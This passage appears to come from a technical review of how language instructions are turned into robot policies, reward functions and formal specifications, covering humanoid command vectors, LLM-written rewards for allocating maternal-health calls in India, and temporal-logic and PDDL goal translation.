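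It is unclear which part of a hypernetwork system causes the most misreadings. The comparison of Llama with BERT suggests that a better encoder helps, and DISC's success on its original instructions fell from 94.3% to 81.2% when BERT replaced its usual encoder, T5-small. But *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot model that failed at a later stage. When the researchers ran it with a reworded instruction but replaced one internal signal, close to the model's output, with the signal from the original wording, success rose from 60% to 96%. The language model had preserved information about the task, but the part that chose the actions had mishandled it. If hypernetworks fail in the same way, more varied wording in training would help more than a larger encoder.

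Another remedy is to reword the instruction. Watts and Cui measured which phrasings worked on a few training tasks, had a language model summarise the results as 10 to 20 rules, and used the rules to rewrite each new instruction once. This raised π0.5's success rate on familiar tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%. Instructions could be rewritten the same way before they reach a hypernetwork, and the user could read the new wording before the robot moved.

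### A data centre with a readable objective

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCoPilot*, use language differently. Their system controls the cooling of a simulated data centre, where operators add servers and change temperature limits more often than engineers can retrain a policy. The hypernetwork receives only numbers, namely the server load and the limits. Language enters earlier, when an operator describes the objective and GPT-3.5-Turbo writes a reward function for it as program code. One published example amounts to

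R = 1 − |T − T*|/5 − 0.5·P/100,000

where T is the room temperature, T* is the target and P is the total power. The program then limits R to values between −1 and 1.

An engineer can check this formula before any training starts. If P is in watts, an error of one degree lowers R by 0.2, as much as 40 kilowatts of power does, and the engineer can decide whether that is the right balance. They could also notice that above 400 kilowatts, R is −1 even at the perfect temperature, so the policy would gain nothing by controlling the temperature. This reward function would be useless for the server upgrade that Li and colleagues mention, which raises the heat load from 700 to 900 kilowatts.

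The system also tests its reward functions automatically. It trains policies with each candidate at the highest and lowest server loads and temperature limits, then asks the language model to improve the candidates based on the results. It uses the best candidate to train expert policies for a range of settings, and the hypernetwork learns to imitate them. All the experts must share the same reward function. When the language model wrote a separate one for each setting, the hypernetwork's training did not converge, presumably because neighbouring settings no longer required similar behaviour.

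In simulation, DCoPilot's average temperature violation stayed below 0.2°C in all five groups of tasks. When limits or servers changed during a 40-day test, violations stayed below 0.1°C, while a system that had to retrain its policy reached about 4°C. DCoPilot's advantage over simpler controllers is smaller. Li and colleagues report violations of 0.77 to 8.78°C for competing methods, but their table lists 0.05 to 0.36°C for PID controllers written by a language model. DCoPilot used less energy than those controllers, or about the same, in every group where the table includes energy use.

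DCoPilot uses no language when it generates a policy for a new temperature limit, so it cannot misread an instruction at that step. A new objective requires repeating the training, which took about 37 minutes for eight settings. DCoPilot works only within the range of loads and limits it was trained on, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee safe temperatures in the worst case. An operator can read the reward function to learn what the experts were trained to do, but cannot tell from it whether the generated policy does the same.

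### Checking a policy that nobody can read

A user could not tell what a policy does by reading its network weights, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections, which changes the list of weights but not the output. The neurons in a layer of 320, the size used in DISC, can be ordered in more than 10⁶⁰⁰ ways.

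Similar weights can also produce opposite behaviour. Ren and colleagues plotted the weights of the policies DISC generated, and the policies for turning a stove on and off were nearest neighbours. They take this as a sign that the hypernetwork groups related tasks sensibly. The result also means that a policy could do the opposite of one the user trusts, even if their weights are close.

The user therefore has to run the policy on test cases, preferably in a simulator. A policy that passes 50 out of 50 independent trials could still fail up to about 6% of the time, and the trials provide little evidence about situations they did not include. TeNet and DISC always generate the same network weights from the same sentence, so an operator can test a policy, store it, and reuse it. HyperVLA's policies also depend on the first camera image, so a sentence that worked in one kitchen produces a different,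 untested policy in another.

Test runs can also help find the cause of a failure. DISC's arm put the green apple in the large red bowl in only 53.3% of trials. It succeeded in 93.3% and 100% of trials with the same apple and the other containers, and in 83.3% with a red apple and the same bowl. Both halves of the instruction therefore worked in other combinations, and the arm was dropping the apple after a poor grip. This suggests that the problem was in the execution step, so rewording the instruction would probably not help.

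An error in translating the description into weights lasts as long as the policy runs. The policy adjusts its movements many times a second, but it has no access to the description, so it cannot detect that it is doing the wrong task. Generating a replacement takes only milliseconds, but the user has to notice the mistake and describe the whole task again. A correction such as "a bit faster" would not work, because TeNet's hypernetwork receives only the new description and has no information about the current speed.

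*Policy Network Diffusion* (Liu and Ye, 2026) generates policies with a diffusion model, the kind of network used to create images, which here turns random noise into network weights. Liu and Ye condition the model on the environment instead of a sentence. In new environments, further training is faster when it starts from the generated weights. A system that trains its policies further would have to test them again afterwards, because the training changes the weights that passed the first test.

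## Steering a trained humanoid controller through its command vector

A command vector only selects among the behaviours of an existing policy, so the same network keeps the robot upright whatever the instruction. A hypernetwork instead produces a new policy for every task description.

In BFM-Zero, Li and colleagues trained such a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, then froze it. The policy has about 32 million weights, and its command vector has 256 numbers. The design comes from Meta Motivo, a controller for a virtual human body that Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) describe in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*.

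Both policies trained in simulation with many different command vectors rather than a list of tasks. During training, a second network compared each policy's movements with motion-capture recordings of people and rewarded resemblance. BFM-Zero used only 2.4 hours of recordings.

### From a reward function to 256 numbers

Both controllers use the forward-backward method, which starts by predicting how often the robot will visit each future state if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The expected total reward is the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits times the reward there. Later visits count for less. In BFM-Zero, a visit one second from now counts about 36% as much as an immediate one.

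Two networks approximate this forecast. The forward network F turns the current state, the action and the command vector z into 256 numbers. The backward network B turns a possible future state into another 256. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives F·B, which estimates how often the robot will visit that future state, relative to how common the state is in the training data.

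For a reward function r, the expected total is then F·z, with

z = (1/N) Σ r(sᵢ)B(sᵢ)

The sum runs over N sample states, 400,000 in BFM-Zero, so the command vector is an average of state features weighted by reward. During training, the policy learned to choose the action with the highest F·z for any command vector, so a new reward function requires no further training.

Suppose each vector had two numbers instead of 256, and the robot is standing in half the sample states, with B = (1, 0), and crouching in the other half, with B = (0, 1). A reward of 1 for crouching and 0 for standing gives z = (0, 0.5). If staying upright has F = (8, 2) and bending the knees has F = (3, 7), their expected total rewards are 1 and 3.5, so the policy bends the knees.

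Users can also specify a pose, in which case the command vector is B of that pose. To make the robot follow a recorded movement, a program updates the command vector as the movement proceeds by averaging B over the next few frames.

Besides following the user's reward, the policy is trained to move like a human, with penalties for slipping feet, joints near their limits and similar faults. A user cannot override this training by raising the reward. A program rescales every command vector to the same length, so multiplying a reward function by ten has no effect. Without the penalties, the real robot became highly unstable, although the scores in simulation hardly changed.

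### Errors in the conversion

The average depends on which states are in the sample. Li and colleagues repeated the conversion with different random samples, and a few of the command vectors for a standing-still reward performed very poorly. With a reward for raised arms, different samples produced different arm positions. States from the motion recordings gave better commands for walking, while states from the robot's own practice gave better ones for crouching and turning on the spot.

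The same instruction could therefore produce two behaviours on two occasions, unless the operator tests one command vector and reuses it.

A list of 256 numbers also cannot represent every reward function exactly. Each command vector implies a reward for every state, and the averaging formula gives the vector whose implied rewards are the best least-squares fit to the requested rewards over all the samples. If high rewards are rare, the fit depends mostly on the many states with low rewards. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* that the implied reward can then be high for states that should score low.

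The method starts from the usual command vector and adjusts it so that the best 5% of states score higher than the rest, with a penalty for moving far from the original fit. It took 1.4 seconds and improved performance on 42 of 45 simulated humanoid tasks, with the largest gains in crawling and raising the arms. The reward functions stayed the same, so the original conversion to a command vector had been losing part of what they specified.

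In BFM-Zero's own simulated tests, the policy averaged 222 out of a possible 500 points on 24 reward functions. An idealised version, with information the real robot lacks and without randomised physics, averaged 299. A perfect score is impossible on some tasks because the robot starts each test standing and needs time to get into position, for example by sitting down.

### Having a language model write the reward

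The most direct way to add language is to have a language model write the reward function, much as GPT-4 filled in reward terms for a planner. Li and colleagues call their policy "receptive to language prompts" for this reason, but they don't report testing it with language. On the real robot, they tested their own rewards for walking, sitting, crouching and raising the wrists, and described the results without scoring them.

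In systems that train a new policy for each reward function, the first reward function a language model writes is often wrong. In *Eureka* (2023), the model rewarded a simulated humanoid for forward speed, and the humanoid learned something like a forward squat jump. A person then had to ask for running. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average candidate reward function fails, so a system needs several attempts to find a good one. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), rewards that a model wrote in one pass without guidance did worse than the alternatives, especially on dynamic and long tasks.

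With a command vector, trying several reward functions would take little compute, because each one requires only another average. The training on human movement might also turn "go forward fast" into a movement closer to running than to jumping, though nobody has tested this.

Sequences are harder to express because these reward functions score one state at a time and averaging discards the order of the states. "Walk forward, then sit down" therefore needs at least two command vectors and a rule for when to switch.

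### Matching a generated video

*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no written reward function. A video model generates a clip of the simulated robot carrying out the instruction. For each frame, an image-matching network finds the most similar moment in the robot's past experience and retrieves the body state recorded at that moment. The command vector is the average of those states' features. The process takes about 25 seconds.

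RLZero was tested on 25 instructions, such as "do lunges" and "cartwheel", with five runs per instruction, using four simulated bodies simpler than a 3D humanoid. The judge model, GPT-4o, compared each run with one from a baseline policy and preferred RLZero in 104 of 125 cases (83.2%). GenRL, which also starts from a generated video but then trains a new policy for three to five hours, was preferred over the baseline in 96 (76.8%). The difference between the two methods could be due to chance, so RLZero's clear advantage over GenRL is speed.

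A win means only that the behaviour looked closer to the instruction than the baseline's did, so an attempt can win even when both fail. The study's numerical score measures how well the robot imitated the matched frames, so a robot that accurately copied the wrong video would still score well.

The video seems to help with translation. When Sikchi and colleagues trained a small network to turn an embedding directly into a command vector, wins on a two-legged walker fell from 32 to 23 out of 35. A user could also watch the video before the robot moves and spot some failures, such as a poor video for "kick". Other failures occur in the matching, which sometimes confused the walker's head with its legs, so the user would also need to see the matched frames.

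RLZero has also controlled a 3D humanoid, but only from existing videos and not from text.

### Aligning text with sequences of commands

Shvetsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan, Don't Pose*, handle sequences by generating a new command vector for every time step. They started from motion recordings with written descriptions and converted each recording into the commands that would make a frozen Meta Motivo-type controller follow it. One network compresses each command sequence to an eighth of its length and is trained to link the compressed sequence to its description, much as TeNet's training does with demonstrations. Another network learns to generate compressed sequences from text, and a decoder expands them into commands.

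On HumanML3D, a collection of 14,616 motions, a separate network ranked descriptions by how well they fitted each generated motion. It ranked the right description in the top three 87.6% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the best earlier system in the comparison. The system did worse on a second measure, which compares the generated motions as a group with real recordings. It scored 1.17 and the best earlier system scored 0.045, where lower is better.

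The motions therefore fit their descriptions better but look less like the recordings. Shvetsov and colleagues attribute the weaker resemblance to the frozen controller, which has its own body, physics and training data. The comparison is also uneven, because the controller had trained on a different collection of motions. Most of the gain in matching came from compression. Removing compression lowered the matching figure to 74.3%, while removing only the alignment with text lowered it to 86.3%.

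The longer test instructions joined three or four descriptions with "then". When the system handled each part separately and joined the commands, it got the order right in 67.1% of three-part cases and 50.9% of four-part cases. When it handled the whole instruction at once, the figures were 39.5% and 32.2%. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which used the known boundaries between parts for the separate method but cut the motion into equal pieces for the all-at-once method.

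### Searching for commands that a reward cannot specify

The reward formula cannot take objects into account, so in *Latent Jacobian Steer*, Swaminathan and colleagues instead describe a task as a series of physical effects. For a sliding shutter, the robot must place its palms under the edge, lift the shutter, move its head and torso through, clear the opening with its whole body, and stand up on the far side.

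A language model helps write code that defines each effect in terms of simulator measurements, with a score to guide the search and a condition for passing. The model has no role in the search itself. The researchers review the code, watch trial runs and correct definitions that allow unintended solutions. This took less than five hours per task.

Random changes to 256 numbers are a poor way to put a hand in a particular place. The search therefore proposes changes to the 29 joint targets and calculates a change in the command vector that would approximately produce them. Let J be the table that shows how much each joint target responds to each command number. For a desired change Δu in the joint targets, the change in the command vector is

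Δz = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λ²I)⁻¹Δu

where I is the identity matrix and λ prevents large changes in directions that barely affect the joints. The simulator tries 1,024 candidates for 0.8 seconds each, carries out the best one for 0.4 seconds, and repeats.

The table shows how many of ten runs completed each task.

| What the search changes | Cross a hurdle | Lift a shutter and pass under it | Open a door while carrying a cube |
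|---|---|---|---|
| Joint targets, converted into commands | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Command vector directly | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Joint targets, overriding the policy | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With retries allowed and the physics randomised, the first method completed all 30 runs and the direct search completed 22. The searches in the first row took roughly two to eight minutes in that test and require measurements and resets that only a simulator provides, so they can prepare behaviours in advance but can't serve as a live language interface.

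BFM-Zero never trained with objects, yet its command vectors can produce these behaviours. So when a request fails, the controller may still be capable of the behaviour, and the fault may lie in how the request was translated into a command vector. A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They added 4 kg to the real robot's torso and had it try to stand on one leg. With the usual command vector, it failed and hit something within five seconds. A command vector found by search kept it balanced for more than 15 seconds.

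### The nearest behaviour available

Sending commands through the frozen policy keeps the robot's movement stable. In the shutter task, in the best run that overrode the policy, the robot crawled under the shutter on its torso and never stood up. Across the effects that both methods completed, the robot used about 40% less mechanical power and its feet slipped less when the search used commands.

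The same stability can hide a wrong result. When Li and colleagues commanded a pose the real robot could not reach, the robot settled into a natural pose close to the target. That is sensible for a robot that might otherwise fall over, but the user got a different pose from the one requested, with no warning. Since the policy turns almost any command vector into a fairly natural movement, smooth motion is not evidence that the language model translated the goal correctly.

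RLZero makes a similar substitution before the robot moves, replacing every video frame with the closest moment in the robot's experience. Shvetsov and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot reliably produce behaviour outside the controller's command space, and that acrobatics, rare motions and interactions with objects remain difficult. The system still returns a sequence of commands for any text.

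For reward functions, a partial check would be easy to add. The fit that produces the command vector also gives an implied reward for every sample state, so the system could warn the user or refuse if these differ greatly from the requested rewards. As Tu and colleagues explain, the fit could be close overall but wrong in the rare states that matter most, so the operator should also simulate the command and measure the reward it earns.

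### Who judged the match

None of these studies asked people whether the robot had done what they meant.

| System | What the words become | Main result | What judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFM-Zero | No test with words | 222 of 500 points in simulation | The reward function itself |
| RLZero | A video, then one command vector | Preferred to a baseline in 83.2% of comparisons | GPT-4o |
| *Plan, Don't Pose* | A sequence of command vectors | Right description in the top three for 87.6% of motions | A trained matching network |
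| *Latent Jacobian Steer* | Measurements that guide a search | 20 of 30 runs, or 30 of 30 with retries | Pass conditions that people had reviewed |

Sikchi and colleagues use GPT-4o in place of human judges and cite earlier work that found a correlation of up to 79.3% with human preferences. The pass conditions in *Latent Jacobian Steer* are the easiest to inspect because they are stated in plain terms, such as that the robot must end up standing beyond the shutter. The search also tries to meet these same conditions, so a gap in a definition would affect both the robot's behaviour and its score. The researchers looked for such gaps in separate development runs before the final tests.

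Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *OMG*, control the same model of robot without a command vector. Their network generates a reference movement from text, and a separate controller makes the robot follow it, which lets them measure translation and execution separately. With the larger of their two networks, the right description was among the top three for 86.9% of the generated movements, and the robot fell while following 0.8% of them. These scores are also automatic, and the 86.9% is not comparable with the 87.6% above because the data differ. But a user can watch a reference movement before the robot attempts it, whereas seeing what a command vector does requires running it in a simulator.

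## Writing the objective that allocates health workers' calls

Language models can also write objectives for controllers that decide who gets help. In India, the non-profit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, so each week health workers phone some of them to encourage them to continue. A controller chooses whom to call, and a single sentence that changes its reward function can redirect calls among thousands of women.

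### Who gets the next call

Researchers model this choice as a restless multi-armed bandit. Each woman is an "arm", like the arm of a slot machine, and calling her pulls it. The arms are restless because the women's listening habits change whether or not anyone calls. A woman counts as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The usual reward is 1 for each week a woman is engaged and 0 otherwise.

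Finding the best plan for thousands of women at once would take too much computation. The controller instead gives each woman a priority score, called the Whittle index, and selects the women with the highest scores. To calculate it, imagine that the programme receives a payment λ for every week in which it does not call her. If her current state is s, her index is the smallest λ for which

Q_λ(s, no call) = Q_λ(s, call)

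where Q_λ is the total reward the programme can expect, including the payments. The more a call would help, the larger the payment needed to make up for not calling.

If only next week matters, the index is w(p₁ − p₀), where w is the reward for an engaged week, p₁ is the woman's chance of being engaged next week if she gets a call, and p₀ is her chance if she doesn't.

Suppose ten women have stopped listening and health workers can call four of them. A call raises the chance of listening next week from 0.4 to 0.6 for each of the six younger women and from 0.5 to 0.6 for each of the four older women.

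| Reward for an engaged week | Index, younger | Index, older | Who gets the four calls | Extra women expected to listen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 0.20 | 0.10 | Younger women | 0.8 |
| 1 for younger, 1.2 for older | 0.20 | 0.12 | Younger women | 0.8 |
| 0.1 for younger, 2.1 for older | 0.02 | 0.21 | Older women | 0.4 |

The second reward function favours older women but gives them no calls. The third gives them all four calls and halves the total benefit. The calls switch to older women when an older woman's engagement counts twice as much as a younger woman's. In a real population, the effect of a call varies from woman to woman, so calls would shift more gradually, but the shift would still be hard to predict from the formula.

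The controller itself has a good record in the field. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes its use from April 2022 to summer 2025. Over that period it served more than 350,000 mothers. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, its calls reduced the loss of engagement by 32% compared with making no calls. Calling women in rotation reduced the loss by 5%, which could be chance. In a later trial, 31% of the women it selected were still taking calcium pills after giving birth, compared with 24% of similar women who had received no call.

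This is evidence only for the execution step, because the reward for an engaged week was always 1. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues mention steering by language model only as a line of research, and all published tests of it are simulations.

### From a health officer's request to a reward function

ARMMAN sometimes wants to favour a disadvantaged group, for example when it expands into a new region. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, had a language model, Gemini Pro, rewrite the reward function for such requests. Their system works as follows:

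1. A health officer types a request, such as "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." The prompt adds a list of the available facts about each woman, including her age band, income, education, language and who owns the phone.
2. The language model writes two candidate reward functions, each a single line of code.
3. A program trains a calling policy for each candidate in simulation.
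4. The program reports what share of all engaged weeks came from each age band, income bracket and so on.
5. The language model chooses the candidate whose report best fits the request, and uses it as an example when writing two more.

Behari and colleagues built the simulation from seven weeks of records on 7,668 mothers and tested 16 requests. For each request, they wrote a reward function to serve as the correct answer. They used that function to score every policy, on a scale where calling mothers at random gets 0 and a policy trained on the correct answer gets 1. Policies trained on the usual reward function averaged 0.57. Those trained on the language model's first attempts averaged 0.85, and those trained on its revised attempts averaged 0.92.

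Revision helped significantly on half of the requests, but it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.92 on a request to favour both the youngest and the oldest women.

The scores depend on how the researchers interpreted the requests. Nearly every request asks for a slight preference, but the correct answers give 0.1 for each week a woman is engaged, or 2.1 if she is in the favoured group, which is 21 times as much. A health officer who asked for a slight preference might be surprised by that. The example in the prompt also contained the multipliers 0.1 and 2, so the language model could match the intended strength of the preference by copying those numbers.

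The report in step 4 could serve as a preview for the officer, but it counts engaged weeks rather than calls, so a group may have a large share only because it is large or listens anyway. It also does not show the shares under the usual reward function, so the officer cannot tell which groups would lose out.

### The right features in the wrong formula

Behari and colleagues also checked whether the language model used the same facts about the women as their own formulas. For many requests it did. Every revised function for favouring Hindi speakers, for example, included the right feature. But the functions for favouring women who do not own their phone included on average only 17% of the right features. The policies for that request still scored 0.97, perhaps because the model had picked other features that correlate with not owning a phone.

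A function can contain the right features but combine them wrongly. For example, if the request is to favour women who are both young and poor, a function that joins the two features with "or" also rewards young women who are well off. Behari and colleagues examined requests that involved several features. Among the functions that contained all the right features, 62 to 90% combined them as intended, depending on the request.

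A formula can also name the right group and have no effect at all. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, trained a small language model to write reward functions for the same programme. One request was to prefer both young and elderly women, and a function they print as an answer is, in part,

R = s + 3·(young or elderly)

where s is 1 if the woman is engaged and 0 if she is not. An elderly woman earns the programme 4 when she is engaged and 3 when she is not. The difference is 1, the same as for everybody else, so the controller has no more reason to call her than before. To change who gets calls, the bonus would have to be multiplied by s. The printed formula may be shorthand for code that does this, but if it ran as printed, the request would change nothing.

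The full function also adds a bonus for women with little education, whom the request did not mention. Anyone who reads the formula can spot this bonus. The missing s is easy to overlook, but a simulation would reveal it immediately because the calls would go to the same women as before. Kim and colleagues argue more generally that a reward function can be judged only by the policy it produces.

### A request with several meanings

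The least clear of the 16 requests asked the system to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone" and give slight preference to the women affected. The researchers meant women whose phone belongs to their husband or family. One of the model's first attempts also included women who cannot read and women who prefer evening calls, which are reasonable guesses.

In a published example of the revision step, the model had to choose between two poor candidates. The first favoured women aged 31 to 50 whose phone belonged to someone else. The second gave its largest bonuses to women under 31, a smaller one to Gujarati speakers, and the smallest to women who used a family phone. The model chose the second. Behari and colleagues cite this as a case where revision did not produce the result they wanted.

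The choice was defensible based on the reports alone. Women without their own phone accounted for 66.2% of engaged weeks under the second candidate and 65.3% under the first. But the simulated group seems to have been too small to reveal what was wrong with the formula. Gujarati speakers contributed no engaged weeks under either candidate, probably because the group included none, so the reports could not show what the formula's bonus for them would do in a region where many women speak Gujarati.

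The system could ask the officer whether "technical challenges" means not owning a phone, because more rounds of revision would not settle what the officer meant. Behari and colleagues likewise expect that health experts would have to step in when a request is unclear.

### Several candidates and a rule for choosing

Some requests are clear but contain two aims that compete for the same calls, such as favouring older women and women with low incomes. In the Decision-Language Model, the language model settles the trade-off when it picks a candidate, and the officer does not find out how. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) moved this choice out of the language model. In its system, the Social Choice Language Model, the language model writes 20 candidate reward functions. A separate program scores each candidate on each part of the request, then combines the scores using a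 rule the user selected.

The rule is a social welfare function, a formula economists use to combine the interests of several people or groups into one number. The system offers three: the sum of the scores, their product, and the lowest score. In this invented example, each score is a group's percentage gain in engagement.

| Candidate | Older women | Women with low incomes | Sum | Product | Lowest |
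|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | **32** | 60 | 2 |
| B | 22 | 8 | 30 | **176** | 8 |
| C | 14 | 12 | 26 | 168 | **12** |
| D | 10 | 9 | 19 | 90 | 9 |

Each rule selects a different candidate. Ranking by the sum selects A, which does almost nothing for women with low incomes, while ranking by the lowest score selects C, which treats the groups most evenly. No rule selects D, because C is better for both groups. If a system returned only D, the officer would have no sign that C existed. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues found that the Decision-Language Model often made choices like D, and sometimes chose a function that left one of the two favoured groups worse off.

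They tested 12 two-part requests on simulated populations of 2,100 women, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. The table shows how engagement changed compared with the usual reward function.

| How the system chose a reward function | Both groups' changes added together | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Language model picks (Decision-Language Model) | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Language model scores each part, highest sum wins | +8.7% | −6.5% |
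| Simulation scores each part, highest sum wins | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Simulation scores each part, highest minimum wins | +11.5% | +2.1% |

The scoring method mattered more than the rule for choosing. When a language model supplied the scores and the highest sum was chosen, the group that did worse ended up slightly further behind than it did under the Decision-Language Model.

In these figures, "low income" means only the lowest income band, and the other features are defined in the same way. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues also calculated results for the three lowest or highest bands, and say that the trends are similar. The methods do rank similarly, but with this wider definition every method left the favoured groups with less engagement, on average, than the usual reward function, so an officer who meant the wider group would have done better to make no request. The best result for the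 two groups added together was −0.4%.

### Effects on women the request did not mention

Because the number of calls is fixed, favouring one group takes calls from others. In one simulation, a request to favour women with low incomes reduced engagement among highly educated women. Users of the Social Choice Language Model can add a goal to keep the distribution of engagement unchanged for any feature the request does not mention. Adding this goal cut such side effects by about two thirds, and the favoured groups gained at least as much as they did without it.

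Adding the same goal to the Decision-Language Model's prompt reduced side effects by less than a tenth and eliminated the favoured groups' average gain of 6.8%. The language model was given the instruction and the simulation reports, but apparently could not reliably balance several aims.

Total engagement is another possible goal. Reward functions from the Decision-Language Model lowered it by 6.2% on average. The Social Choice Language Model lowered it by only 3.9% when total engagement was an explicit goal. An officer might accept that loss to reach a neglected group, but only if the system reports it.

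The scores make these trade-offs visible, but they depend on how the language model interprets each part of the request. To score a candidate on "low income", the system first has the model write a reward function for that part alone. If the model gets the phrase wrong, the candidates and their scores may share the mistake, so an officer would need to check these single-aim functions as well as the final choice.

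The simulated effects of calls are also partly invented. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues generated them from formulas based on age, income and education because too few women had received calls to estimate the effects reliably. The gains and losses above illustrate how the selection rules behave, but they don't predict what would happen to ARMMAN's callers. A preview for real use would need better estimates of who benefits from a call.

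### Later versions

Simulating every candidate takes time, and a charity may not want to send data about its beneficiaries to an outside company. The small model that Kim and colleagues trained can run on the charity's own computers and writes a reward function without simulating it first. In their simulations, the best version scored 3 to 5% lower than the Decision-Language Model running on Gemini 2.0, a much larger model. The charity would still have to simulate the chosen function to preview its effects.

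The small model learned from another language model's judgements about which of two reward functions had led to the better allocation of calls. The judge compared each pair ten times, and its votes were often split. Training therefore treated the share of votes q as uncertain by up to

√(ρ·q(1 − q))

where ρ sets the degree of caution. With seven votes out of ten and ρ at 0.1, the margin is about 0.14, so the true share could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.84. Training assumed whichever value in that range counted most against the model's current preference, which discouraged it from becoming confident about pairs that divided the judge.

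In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) object that the earlier systems replace a reward function that an organisation may have spent years refining. Their system keeps the original and lets the language model add only a bonus. After each round, a report compares the original goal with the new one. In their example, the original reward falls from 82.4 to 80.7 while coverage of the favoured group rises from 22.0% to 27.5%. An officer could use such a report to decide whether the added coverage justifies the lost reward. However, the bonus printed in the paper depends only on a woman's features, so it would have no effect unless the program added it only when she was engaged or received a call.

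*Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) describes having to turn expert advice into an explicit numerical reward as a practical bottleneck, because expressing nuanced guidance in numbers takes effort and expertise.

### Comparing behaviour one criterion at a time

A language model can also help set an objective without writing a formula. In *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini compared pairs of recorded movements by a simulated four-legged robot. It judged separately which movement kept closer to the requested speed, which was more stable and which was smoother. A neural network learned from these comparisons to score movements on each criterion, and the robot's reward was based on the weighted sum of the scores.

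Asking separate questions made the model's judgements more accurate. When a single prompt asked for all three rankings, the model agreed with an expert's formulas 67% of the time on speed, 67% on stability and 98% on smoothness. With a separate prompt for each criterion and a majority vote over repeated answers, agreement rose to 88% on speed and 76% on stability, and stayed at 98% on smoothness. The resulting policies followed speed commands better than policies trained on reward code written by a language model, and about as well as those trained on the expert's reward function.

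Chen and colleagues set the weight of each criterion by hand instead of leaving it to the language model. On easy ground, they used 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness. They raised the smoothness weight to 0.25 for stairs and obstacles, where stumbling is more likely.

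## Translating goals into formal statements that software can check

A reward function scores behaviour but doesn't specify what score is enough. A language model can instead translate an instruction into a formal statement that any given behaviour either satisfies or violates. A planner searches for actions that satisfy the statement, and a program called a verifier can check a plan or a recording against it. Formal statements can also specify the order in which things must happen, which the humanoid robot's reward functions could not.

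### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

Temporal logic adds time to ordinary logic. In its most common form, linear temporal logic, a statement applies to a whole sequence of steps and uses four main operators:

- G a: a is true now and at every later step ("always").
- F a: a is true now or at some later step ("eventually").
- X a: a is true at the next step.
- a U b: b becomes true now or later, and a is true at every step before that ("until").

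The usual symbols for "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) join these together. Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *nl2spec*, translate "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g" as

G(r → F g)

The statement requires every request to be followed by a grant, at the same step or a later one. A system violates it by ignoring even one request, but can take a year to respond and still satisfy it, because the operator F ("eventually") sets no deadline.

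Signal temporal logic adds deadlines and measured quantities. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, give an example about an automatic gearbox. During the next 12 seconds, whenever the car is faster than 45 metres per second, the engine should "remain below 2700 rpm within four seconds". Their formula is

G[0,12](speed > 45 → F[1,4](rpm < 2700))

The numbers in square brackets are seconds, counted from the moment the operator applies. Even here, translating the sentence means choosing one interpretation. An engine that dips below 2,700 briefly and then speeds up again can satisfy the formula, although "remain" suggests that it should stay below.

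### One sentence, two formulas

Suppose a household robot has its charger in the kitchen, and its owner tells it to "visit the kitchen and then avoid the hall". Two reasonable translations are

1. F(kitchen ∧ G ¬hall)
2. ¬kitchen U (kitchen ∧ G ¬hall)

Formula 1 requires the robot to make at least one visit to the kitchen after which it never enters the hall. Formula 2 requires the robot to stay out of the hall from its first moment in the kitchen.

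The robot starts at its charger in the kitchen, goes through the hall, returns to the kitchen, and then moves to the study and stays there. This path satisfies formula 1, because the robot never enters the hall after its second visit to the kitchen. It breaks formula 2, because the robot started in the kitchen.

An owner means formula 2 if they have just washed the hall floor, and formula 1 if they want the robot to finish a job in the hall first. The sentence fits both, so even a perfect language model could not choose between them from the words alone.

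The position of a bracket can matter just as much. *ConformalNL2LTL* describes a robot that should "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there". *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) reports that the language model wrote

F(monument3 ∧ photo) ∧ G monument3

when the correct formula was

F(monument3 ∧ photo ∧ G monument3)

The incorrect version requires the robot to be at the monument at every step, including the first. If the robot starts anywhere else, no plan can satisfy this requirement, so a planner would at least report a problem. With the wrong kitchen formula, however, the planner would find a plan and the robot would carry it out.

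### Goals for a planner

The Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, describes a planning problem in two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, with the conditions each one requires and the effects it has. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, use several such domains, including one in which a robot arm moves blocks. In one of their examples, block 2 is on top of block 3, block 1 stands alone, and the instruction is to invert each stack. In PDDL the goal is

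(:goal (and (arm-empty) (on-table b1) (clear b1) (on-table b2) (on b3 b2) (clear b3)))

"Clear" means nothing is on top of the block. A conventional planner then works out the moves without help from the language model.

Different texts can express the same goal. Here (on-table b1), (on-table b2) and (on b3 b2) would be enough, as the other three conditions follow from them. Removing (on-table b1) as well would change the goal, because a single tower with block 1 on top would then count as success.

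### Well-formed and correct

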